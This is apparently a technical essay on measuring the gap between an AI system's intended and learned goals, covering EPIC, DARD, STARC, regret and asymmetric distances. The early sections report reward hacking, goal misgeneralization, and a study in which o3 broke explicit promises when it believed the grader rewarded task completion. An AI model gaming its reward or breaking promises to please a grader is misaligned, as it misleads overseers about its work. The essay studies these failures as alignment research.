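# Should the distance between an intended goal and a learned goal be asymmetric?

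## Intended goals, learned goals and two kinds of asymmetry

An AI system's intended goal is what its developers want it to pursue. They usually can't enter that goal directly, so they train the system by repeatedly rewarding or correcting its behavior. Its learned goal is what it in fact pursues once it is running. The two goals can differ, and researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to get AI systems to pursue what people intend) need a notion of distance between goals to measure by how much. Most of the distances they have published are symmetric, meaning that swapping the intended and learned goals leaves the number unchanged. Usually an upward error also counts the same as a downward error of the same size. Whether a good measure should have these properties is a harder question than it looks, partly because "asymmetric" can mean lacking either one, and the two meanings are easy to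 confuse.

### How a learned goal comes to differ

Sometimes the feedback is at fault. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward. Designers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they score a stand-in, or proxy, that they hope is correlated with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases in which a system optimizes an imperfect proxy and does badly on the true reward. It mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The paper calls a proxy "hackable" if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that A scores higher than B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers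 became more persuasive to the people checking them, but no more accurate.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its feedback is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the feedback did not favor the intended goal. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal.

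An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they paired it with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and accumulated negative reward, whereas an agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalize badly.

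In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model had learned a goal of this kind, that of pursuing whatever the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) will reward. They trained copies of the model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version from a run without safety training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

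### Reward, policy, return and regret

To put a number on the gap, one needs a few definitions. Take an assistant that orders supplies for an office once a week.

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step, higher being better. In symbols it is R(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the situation that results. Here R stands for the intended goal and R-hat for the learned one. A policy is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events,

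G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Chance can enter through the policy or the world, so one policy may lead to many courses of events. Its expected return is the average over them, J(π) = E[G]. These are the standard definitions, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, use them too.

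Suppose the intended goal gives 10 points to a week in which the storeroom holds what the staff need and 4 points to a week in which it is overfull. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and assume that one week's order doesn't affect the next week. Over three weeks, ordering the right amount returns 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, and overfilling the storeroom every week returns 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84. An assistant that chose between the two orders by tossing a fair coin each week would have an expected return of 18.97.

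Now suppose that in training the assistant came to dread running out, so that its learned goal gives the overfull storeroom 12 points and the well-stocked one 10. Acting on that goal, it overfills every week. Regret is the value that this loses by the intended goal:

regret = J(π*) − J(π-hat),

where π* is the best policy by R, π-hat is the best policy by R-hat, and J uses R throughout. The regret is 27.1 − 10.84 = 16.26, and it can never be negative, since no policy beats π* by R's own scoring. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same kind of subtraction for language models that choose among several sampled answers with a learned reward. Note the division of labor in the formula. R-hat picks the policy, and R alone decides what the policy is worth.

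### What symmetry asserts

Mathematicians call a distance d a metric if it meets four conditions, for any x, y and z:

- d(x, x) = 0: a thing is at no distance from itself.
- d(x, y) > 0 when x and y differ.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x). This is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z): a detour through y is never shorter than going direct. This is the triangle inequality.

For reward functions, the positivity condition is too strict. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change how it ranks policies, so one may well want the original and the doubled version to be at distance zero. A pseudometric allows this and keeps the other conditions, including symmetry. The best-known published reward distances are pseudometrics. Dropping symmetry but keeping the triangle inequality gives a quasi-metric, such as walking time between mountain villages, where going uphill takes longer than going down.

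Symmetry is a harmless assumption for distances between towns on a map, but for goals it is a substantive claim that the size of the gap does not depend on which goal the designers wanted. The purpose of measuring the gap gives no reason to believe this. Skalse and colleagues explain that such a measure is meant to evaluate a method that learns rewards from data, by comparing the learned reward with the true one, so the true reward is the standard and the learned reward is what is being evaluated.

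The definition of hackability in earlier work on reward hacking has the same oddity. It is symmetric, because if the proxy favors policy A and the true reward favors policy B, swapping the two reward functions only swaps A and B. Skalse and colleagues call this "counter-intuitive", since their work is motivated by the distinction between a proxy and the true reward. They considered restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy steadily improves, but found that this leads back to the original definition, since a step from B to A is already such a sequence. They then introduced a one-way relation called simplification. One reward function simplifies another if it erases some of the other's distinctions between policies without reversing any or adding new ones. Hackability is symmetric because it depends only on whether the two reward functions conflict somewhere,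 and a different relation between the same functions could be asymmetric.

### Role asymmetry and sign asymmetry

Let d(x, y) be the distance from a target x to a result y. The distance has role asymmetry if swapping the target and the result changes it, so that d(x, y) differs from d(y, x). It has sign asymmetry if overshooting a fixed target by e counts differently from undershooting it by e, so that d(x, x + e) differs from d(x, x − e).

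When the distance depends only on the difference y − x, the two kinds of asymmetry are the same property. In that case d(x, y) = f(y − x) for some function f, and a result that exceeds the target by e is at distance f(e). Swapping the target and the result gives a distance of f(−e), and so does keeping the target fixed and missing low by e.

Once the distance depends on something besides the difference, that argument fails. Take d(x, y) = ((y − x)/x)², the squared error as a fraction of the target. With a target of 10, results of 12 and 8 both score 0.04, so there is no sign asymmetry at all. Make 12 the target and 10 the result, and the score is (2/12)², about 0.028. The size of the miss has not changed, but the formula now divides it by a bigger target. All four combinations are possible:

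| Distance | Target 10, result 12 | Target 10, result 8 | Target 12, result 10 | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (y − x)² | 4 | 4 | 4 | neither |
| ((y − x)/x)² | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.028 | role only |
| 2·\|y − x\|/(x + y), for positive x and y | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.182 | sign only |
| 3 per unit over, 1 per unit under | 6 | 2 | 2 | both |

Forecasters struggled with this distinction for years. A popular score for forecasts, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each miss by the actual value. Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, a blog post by the statistician Rob Hyndman, recounts how Spyros Makridakis argued in 1993 that the score penalizes forecasts above the actual value more than equal misses below it. He pointed out that a forecast of 100 gives an error of 33% when the actual value is 150, while a forecast of 150 gives an error of 50% when the actual value is 100. But this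 example swaps the forecast and the actual value, rather than holding the actual value fixed and varying the forecast.

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, made the comparison correctly by holding the actual value fixed. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have an error of 10% on the old score. The "symmetric" replacement divides by the average of the forecast and actual value (the "sign only" formula in the table), which gives errors of about 9.5% and 10.5%. The replacement was meant to correct a supposed sign asymmetry, but it removed a role asymmetry and introduced a sign asymmetry.

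The original complaint had some basis, because a forecast that cannot go below zero can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. However, this describes which errors are possible, not how the score treats errors of equal size. According to Hyndsight, the importance of symmetry depends entirely on the problem.

The two asymmetries are just as easy to confuse when comparing goals. The argument that the intended goal is special because it is the standard for judging the learned one supports role asymmetry. The argument that an assistant that does too much is more dangerous than one that does too little supports sign asymmetry. Neither argument supports the other's conclusion unless the distance depends only on the difference between the goals. A reward function is also a list of numbers, so the learned goal may not be "above" or "below" the intended one overall. For example,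 it can score one option 8 points too high and another 8 points too low, which leaves no single sign for the overall error.

### Three senses of "overshoot"

Sign asymmetry also requires deciding what there is too much of. For example, the office might want the ordering assistant to keep ten reams of paper and enough toner in stock.

| What is off | Overshoot | Undershoot |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It keeps 50 reams in stock | It keeps 3, and the printer runs out |
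| Valuation | It scores a bulk deal at 12 that the office would score at 4 | It scores a reliable new supplier at 2 that the office would score at 9 |
| Scope | It also cares about collecting the supplier's loyalty points | It cares about paper and ignores toner |

In everyday use, "too much" refers to quantity, as in doing too much of something wanted. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more are left standing. The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. Their agent got good at chopping before it learned to hold back, so it cleared the trees from most of its worlds and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Even here, whether the agent did "too much" depends on what one counts, because its excessive chopping soon left it with too little wood.

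Valuation concerns the scores themselves. The learned goal overvalues an option when R-hat is higher than R for that option, and undervalues it when R-hat is lower. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a proxy reward far above the true reward for some action in some situation, which is overvaluation. But it measures misalignment as the average absolute gap between the two rewards over the situations and actions that a policy reaches. Taking the absolute value removes the sign of the gap, which the definition depends on.

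Undervaluation can also lead to worse choices. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies policies that decide which measurements to collect before making a prediction. The stand-in objective equals the target objective minus a penalty for uncertainty from limited data, so it never overvalues a policy. Regret arises only when the best policy leads to more uncertain states than the chosen one does, which happens when the best policy relies on situations that are rare in the data.

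A goal's scope is the set of things it covers. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A goal that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). If the goal counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. So a goal can be too narrow without ever ranking a worse job above a better one.

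*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence from agents in simple mazes that a learned goal can be too wide in scope. Brown and Young trained each agent to reach an object of one shape and color, then retrained most of the agents on a second object. Attachments to features of the first object survived the retraining, even when those features had no part in the new objective.

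An assistant can overshoot in one of these senses without overshooting in the others. One that overvalues empty shelves will order too little paper, which is overshoot in valuation but undershoot in quantity. One that cares, unasked, about the supplier's carbon emissions has too wide a scope, and may also order too little. Mathematically, excess scope can be treated as an error in valuation, since caring about loyalty points means giving weight to something that the intended goal weights at zero. The assistant overvalues orders that earn loyalty points if that weight is positive, and undervalues them if it is negative. Overvaluation need not change what the assistant does. If the learned goal added 5 to the score of every possible week, the assistant would overvalue every week, but over a fixed three weeks it would place the same orders, with zero regret.

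## Symmetric distances between reward functions

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to subtract one from the other and see how large the differences are, but this doesn't measure disagreement. Suppose the office's intended goal R also gives 1 point to a week in which the storeroom runs empty, so that it scores the three kinds of week (well stocked, overfull, empty) at 10, 4 and 1. The L2 distance, the usual measure of numerical difference, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L2 distance between R and 100R is about 1,071, although both rank every policy in the same order. The distance between R/1,000 and −R/1,000 is about 0.02, although the first ranks a well-stocked storeroom highest and the second ranks it lowest. Skalse and colleagues reject the L2 distance because of cases like these.

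Researchers have more often compared reward functions indirectly, by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring its behavior by the intended one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain how this can mislead. The policy may behave badly because training failed, even though the learned reward is right. It may also behave well even though the learned reward is wrong. For example, if the user prefers A to B to C and the agent has learned to prefer A to C to B, the agent will correctly go to A. But if A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the worst of the three. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the reward functions directly, without training a policy. Most later distances are modeled on theirs, which is called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

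### EPIC and DARD

EPIC starts by removing a kind of difference that never affects which policy is best. Designers often add bonuses to a reward function to speed up learning, and one family of bonuses, called potential shaping, is harmless:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the potential Φ is any rule that gives a number to each situation. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a situation s′ and loses the same discounted amount when it leaves one step later. Over a long run, these gains and losses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting situation, which no policy can change.

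To strip out shaping, EPIC replaces each reward function with a standard version, a step called canonicalization:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, so the three added terms are the average reward for a step out of s′, for a step out of s, and for any step. For example, suppose a storeroom is either low or full, with potentials of 0 and 10, only one action and γ = 0.9. Shaping gives 9 for going from low to full, −10 for going from full to low, −1 for staying full and 0 for staying low. Steps out of "low" average 4.5, steps out of "full" average −5.5, and all steps average −0.5. For the step from low to full, the formula gives 9 + 0.9(−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9(−0.5) = 0, and the other three steps also come to 0. Since the formula is linear, it also removes these bonuses when a designer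 adds them to any other reward function.

Next comes the comparison. EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the two canonicalized reward functions over a chosen collection of steps, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation ignores scale, so R and 100R are at distance 0, and R and −R are at distance 1 however small R is. Unrelated reward functions, which have a correlation of zero, are at distance about 0.71. The ordering assistant's learned goal scored a well-stocked week at 10 and an overfull one at 12. Every week starts afresh, so there is only one situation, and shaping can only add a constant, which does not affect the correlation. If the learned goal also scores an empty week at 1, and the three kinds of week count equally, its correlation with R is 0.63 and the distance is 0.43 in both directions.

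Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but the limit depends on the coverage distribution. To show how much, they built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. On steps from a randomly acting policy, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward function learned by regression. Yet policies trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, while those trained on the regression reward had a true return of −5.47, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. Errors on rarely sampled steps have little effect on the EPIC distance, even if a trained policy would go straight to them. When the coverage distribution also included an expert's steps, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

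Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected to a different feature. EPIC pairs situations at random, so it evaluates reward functions on steps that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues had accepted this deliberately, because a step that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment. But a learned reward function's values there are likely to be arbitrary, since its training data contained nothing similar. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) keeps the Pearson distance and changes the averages:

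C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a situation that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. This requires a model of how the environment behaves. The last term still pairs S′ with a situation that may not be able to follow it, so some impossible steps creep back in. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three situations in a fixed loop, where two reward functions agree on every possible step and still have a positive DARD distance.

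### STARC

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances. Each distance consists of a canonicalization, a normalization and a final measurement.

Its canonicalization removes more than EPIC's does. Suppose a delivery arrives on time half the time. A reward of 10 for an on-time delivery and 4 for a late one is worth the same to the assistant, on average, as a reward of 7 either way. Moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average is called S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that shows why it matters: two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A STARC canonicalization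 c must be linear, must turn R into a reward function that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, and must give two reward functions the same result exactly when those are their only differences. One that is easy to estimate is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from situation s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and the average runs over the situations S′ that action a can lead to. Skalse and colleagues call it Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. The values V act as a potential and cancel any shaping, and the averaging cancels redistribution.

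Normalization divides the result by its size, n(c(R)), which removes scale. Any norm will do for n, including the L2 length or the gap between the best and the worst policy's return. A reward function that is zero everywhere after canonicalization stays as it is. The last part is an ordinary metric m between the two results:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

For the assistant, VAL with a random policy subtracts the average, which turns 10, 4, 1 into 5, −1, −4 and 10, 12, 1 into 2.33, 4.33, −6.67. Dividing each by its L2 length gives (0.77, −0.15, −0.62) and (0.28, 0.52, −0.80), which are 0.86 apart. Skalse and Abate halve the L2 distance so that it ranges from 0 to 1, which gives 0.43, the same as EPIC. The two distances are equal only because the example has a single situation and no randomness.

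### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small when, and only when, optimizing one reward function instead of the other does little harm. They split this into two conditions. A pseudometric d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

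If R₁ is the intended goal and R₂ is the learned one, the left side is the drop in return under the intended goal when the system moves from π₁ to π₂. The condition J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) restricts this to moves that are no worse under the learned goal. The bracket is the range between the best and worst possible returns under the intended goal, so the inequality limits the loss as a share of that range. U must be the same for every pair of reward functions. Moving from well-stocked weeks to overfull ones lowers the office's return by 6 points out of a range of 9, at a distance of 0.43, so U must be at least 6/(9 × 0.43), or about 1.6.

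A pseudometric is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

So a large distance guarantees that some change the learned goal permits would score much worse under the intended goal. The definition also requires the distance to be 0 if both goals are indifferent between all policies. Completeness therefore prevents false alarms, while soundness prevents false reassurance. No distance could be complete across all environments. As Gleave and colleagues note, if the next situation is random regardless of what the agent does, regret is always zero, even if the reward functions are very different. STARC metrics avoid this problem because each one is defined for a particular environment.

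Every STARC metric is sound and complete, but EPIC is neither. Its upper bound on regret is proportional to the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even if all policies earn nearly the same return. It can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete pseudometrics, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that

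ℓ · d₁(R₁, R₂) ≤ d₂(R₁, R₂) ≤ u · d₁(R₁, R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That seems a little strong, since "up to constant factors" leaves room for two metrics to put the same reward functions in a different order of closeness, and their own experiment found that the choice among STARC metrics matters.

### How well the distances track regret

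The researchers compared 223 pseudometrics, built by combining different canonicalizations, normalizations and final metrics. They generated small random environments, each with 32 situations and 4 actions, and computed distances for 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They measured how closely each pseudometric correlated with regret, counting only the regret of optimal policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
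|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, L1 norm | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric. The choice of norm and metric could matter even more than the choice of canonicalization. With one combination, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalization fell to 0.052.

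STARC distances are harder to compute in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the researchers had to estimate one by sampling. The estimates put four altered reward functions in the expected order of distance from the original, but the estimate was 0.90 for one that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0. For the reward function with the opposite sign, it was 1.71. The ranking is usable, but a developer can learn little from a single estimate about how close a learned reward is to the intended one.

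More recent work has mostly tried to make such distances easier to compute or more robust. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study data that contain only a few of the possible steps. In their illustration, EPIC's canonicalized value for one step should stay constant, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with complete data to 7.36 with about 77% of the steps missing. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds terms to the canonicalization and then takes the Pearson distance as before. They also criticize STARC's use of V, because estimating it can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

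Another approach is to compare rankings. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), is a symmetric measure of how closely two orderings of possible courses of events agree, from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to score learned rewards against the true ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does the same, using it instead of training policies partly because it covers the whole ranking and not only the top.

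EPIC is still used, with mixed results. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a lower EPIC distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested something close to this with reward functions that language models wrote and revised for simulated robots. Those rewards were much closer to the benchmark's own reward than random ones were, with distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 versus 0.65 on one set of tasks. But closeness had almost no relation to how well the trained robots scored, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks. This doesn't refute EPIC's guarantee, which concerns optimal policies. Training was short, so a reward that was easy to learn from could beat a more faithful one. The coverage distribution also came only from competent behavior, the kind of narrow coverage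 that had hidden Mirage's flaw.

### Why require symmetry?

The literature contains little argument for symmetry. In a 2025 summary of the STARC paper, its lead author, Joar Skalse, says that the distance should probably be a pseudometric, and therefore symmetric, because this "comes with several nice mathematical properties". Skalse and Abate's reason is that pseudometrics provide a well-defined notion of distance for mathematical analysis. Gleave and colleagues say a reward distance should be a pseudometric, and NPEC, one of the alternatives they tested, is not one because it need not be symmetric. They had better reasons than symmetry to prefer EPIC, since NPEC was also slow and sensitive to the coverage distribution.

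The most practical benefit that Gleave and colleagues describe comes from the triangle inequality. If the true reward R is expensive to consult, a benchmark's creators can build a stand-in R-P within ε of it, and then

D(R-hat, R) ≤ D(R-hat, R-P) + ε.

A quasi-metric would allow the same shortcut, provided that ε bounds the distance from R-P to R and not the reverse. Symmetry suits some other uses. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering learned rewards when the true reward is unavailable, and Nyanhongo and colleagues classify agents by finding the known agents whose rewards are most similar to theirs. In both cases the rewards being compared have equal standing, unlike a learned goal and an intended goal.

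The uniqueness result also doesn't show that a good distance must be symmetric, because it covers only pseudometrics, which are symmetric by definition. It relies mainly on the two inequalities, which keep d between fixed multiples of the worst-case share of value lost. Unless the intended goal gives all policies the same value, an asymmetric measure that satisfied both inequalities would also agree with STARC up to constant factors, so worst-case losses in the two directions can differ only by a bounded factor.

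Within that factor, the loss can differ a good deal depending on which reward function is the intended one, while the symmetric distance stays the same. With the assistant that scores overfull weeks at 12, the office loses 6 points a week out of a range of 9. If the roles were reversed, so that the office valued overfull weeks at 12 and the assistant had learned 10, 4 and 1, the office would lose 2 points out of a range of 11. The distance is 0.43 in both cases. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves in general that the loss from planning with one reward function and judging by another need not be symmetric.

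Symmetric distances also leave out the direction of the error. Suppose the assistant undervalues overfull weeks by 8 points instead of overvaluing them by 8, so that its scores are 10, −4 and 1. It now buys the right amount and loses nothing. Yet the EPIC distance falls only from 0.43 to 0.34, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, applied to single weeks, is 1/3 for both assistants because each ranks one pair of weeks wrongly. Some distance is still warranted, since the second assistant would choose an empty storeroom over an overfull one if those were the only options. But neither measure shows that only the first assistant is already costing the office money.

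The difference in regret is sharpest when only one of the two cares how full the storeroom is. If only the assistant cares, nothing it orders can cause any regret, but if only the office cares, the assistant may choose the worst order every week. Skalse and Abate's standard STARC metric puts the two goals 0.5 apart in both cases.

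## One-way distances: regret and quasi-metrics

Regret is an obvious candidate for a one-way distance, because the learned goal selects the policy and the intended goal judges it. Write Reg(R, R-hat) for the regret, judged by the intended goal R, of following the best policy by the learned goal R-hat. If several policies tie for best by R-hat, the cautious choice is the one that does worst by R. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) discusses a version of this regret for reward functions learned from demonstrations, taking the largest loss over all situations and time steps. The paper calls it only a "(pre)metric", meaning that it is never negative and is zero between a reward function and itself. A premetric need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality, and this one fails both conditions.

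### Swapping the goals

Suppose the ordering assistant has to pick one of three suppliers, called North, South and East, and two reward functions score them like this:

| | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the office intends R₁ and the assistant has learned R₂, the assistant picks North and the office loses 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the office intends R₂ and the assistant has learned R₁, the assistant picks South and the office loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, fifty times as much. The assistant ranks North and South in the wrong order in both cases, but the loss is much smaller in the first because the two options have nearly equal rewards under R₁. The ratio between the losses has no upper limit. For example, changing the 0.99 to 0.9999 raises it to 5,000.

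With equal weight on the three suppliers, the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.26, whichever reward function the office intends. Gleave and colleagues point out that their regret bound holds in both directions "by symmetry". Such a bound must be at least as large as the larger of the two losses, so an office with only 0.01 at stake can't learn from it that its risk is small.

One-way measures don't always run in the direction that matters to designers, either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. They keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount. They measure success by the most that the truly best policy falls short under any of the reward functions they kept. This scores the policy by the learned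 reward, so it is Reg(R-hat, R), not Reg(R, R-hat). Leaving aside how they scale rewards, an office that intends R₂ and has an assistant that learned R₁ would get only 0.01 from this measure and then lose 0.5. The measure suits their aim of finding reward functions that make the true best policy optimal. But a reward function that gives every action the same score also passes perfectly, so they need further steps to avoid choosing one.

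### The worst case over all pairs of policies

STARC's guarantees cover any change of policy that doesn't lower the return by the learned goal, not only a move to the best policy. Let W(R, R-hat) be the largest loss by R that such a change can cause, as a share of R's range of returns. In the supplier example both ranges are 1, and W comes out the same in both directions:

- The office intends R₁ and the assistant has learned R₂. The assistant switches from always using South to tossing a coin between North and East. By R₂ both policies are worth 0.5. By R₁ the value falls from 1 to 0.495, a loss of 0.505.
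- The office intends R₂ and the assistant has learned R₁. The assistant switches from always using North to using South 99% of the time and East 1%. By R₁ both policies are worth 0.99. By R₂ the value falls from 1 to 0.495, again a loss of 0.505.

The fifty-fold difference has vanished. The exact tie is special to small examples like this one, but something close to it holds in general. Soundness puts a ceiling on W and completeness puts a floor under it, both proportional to the same symmetric distance d. So, as long as neither goal gives all policies the same value,

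W(R₁, R₂) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂) = U · d(R₂, R₁) ≤ (U/L) · W(R₂, R₁).

The same argument works with the goals swapped, so the two worst-case losses always differ by at most a factor of U/L, which depends on the environment but not on the goals.

A direct argument improves the constant to 2 when there are finitely many situations and actions. Suppose the returns of the two goals, J₁ and J₂, are each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a change of policy doesn't lower J₂, then for any λ ≥ 0 it can't lower J₁ by more than the range of J₁ − λJ₂, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values over all policies. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest of these ranges is W(R₁, R₂). Let w be the worst-case loss in the other direction, W(R₂, R₁). Then J₂ − μJ₁ has range w for some μ ≥ 0. Since J₂ has range 1 and μJ₁ has range μ, μ must lie within w of 1. Replacing μ with 1 therefore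 adds at most w to the range, so J₂ − J₁ has a range of at most 2w. J₁ − J₂ has the same range, so taking λ = 1 shows that W(R₁, R₂) is at most 2w. The same argument works with the goals swapped, so neither worst-case loss is more than twice the other.

A factor of 2 does occur. Add a fourth supplier, West, and let R₁ score the four at 1, 1, 0 and 0, and R₂ at 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the office intends R₁, an assistant that has learned R₂ may switch from South to East, which it scores equally, and the office loses 1. If the office intends R₂, no change that R₁ permits costs more than 0.5. (NPEC, Gleave and colleagues' possibly asymmetric alternative to EPIC, has a similar form. It rescales one reward function to fit the other as closely as possible, then reports the remaining difference as a share of the other's size.)

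So the amount of role asymmetry depends on which regret one picks. It can be unlimited with best-policy regret, but it is at most a factor of 2 with the worst case over all pairs. The worst case is nearly symmetric for much the same reason that hackability is symmetric, since both depend on conflicts between two rankings.

Which one is right depends on how well the system optimizes. An assistant that has learned R₂ and can choose freely has no reason to choose randomly between North and East, since North alone scores twice as much. The 0.505 therefore overstates the danger for a competent optimizer. But training can stop at a mediocre policy, or the best option can become unavailable. Best-policy regret covers neither case. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive metrics. I read the near-symmetry of STARC's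 worst case as a consequence of that strong definition, not as evidence that the two goals have equal standing.

### Small losses that add up to a large one

Best-policy regret has a more serious defect than its sensitivity to assumptions about optimization. Take three goals over four suppliers:

| | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
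| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Regret can violate the triangle inequality. If an office intends A and its assistant learned B, the assistant picks South and the office loses 0.1. If the office intends B and the assistant learned C, the assistant picks East and the office loses 0.01. Under the triangle inequality, an office that intends A with an assistant that learned C would lose at most 0.11. But that assistant picks East, which is worth 0 under A, so the office loses 1, the most it could lose.

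This rules out the shortcut that Gleave and colleagues valued, in which a stand-in that is easy to evaluate replaces a true reward that is hard to evaluate. Let A be the true reward, B the stand-in and C the learned reward. B has low regret against A, and C has very low regret against B, yet C has the highest possible regret against A. This happens because Reg(A, B) depends only on the supplier that B ranks highest. It ignores East, which B scores almost as high and A scores at the bottom. The worst case over all pairs, W(A, B), does reflect the problem. It is already 1 because B gives North and East the same score.

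Some distances fail the triangle inequality only mildly. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that its two reward distances break it but satisfy a relaxed version,

d(x, z) ≤ ρ · (d(x, y) + d(y, z)),

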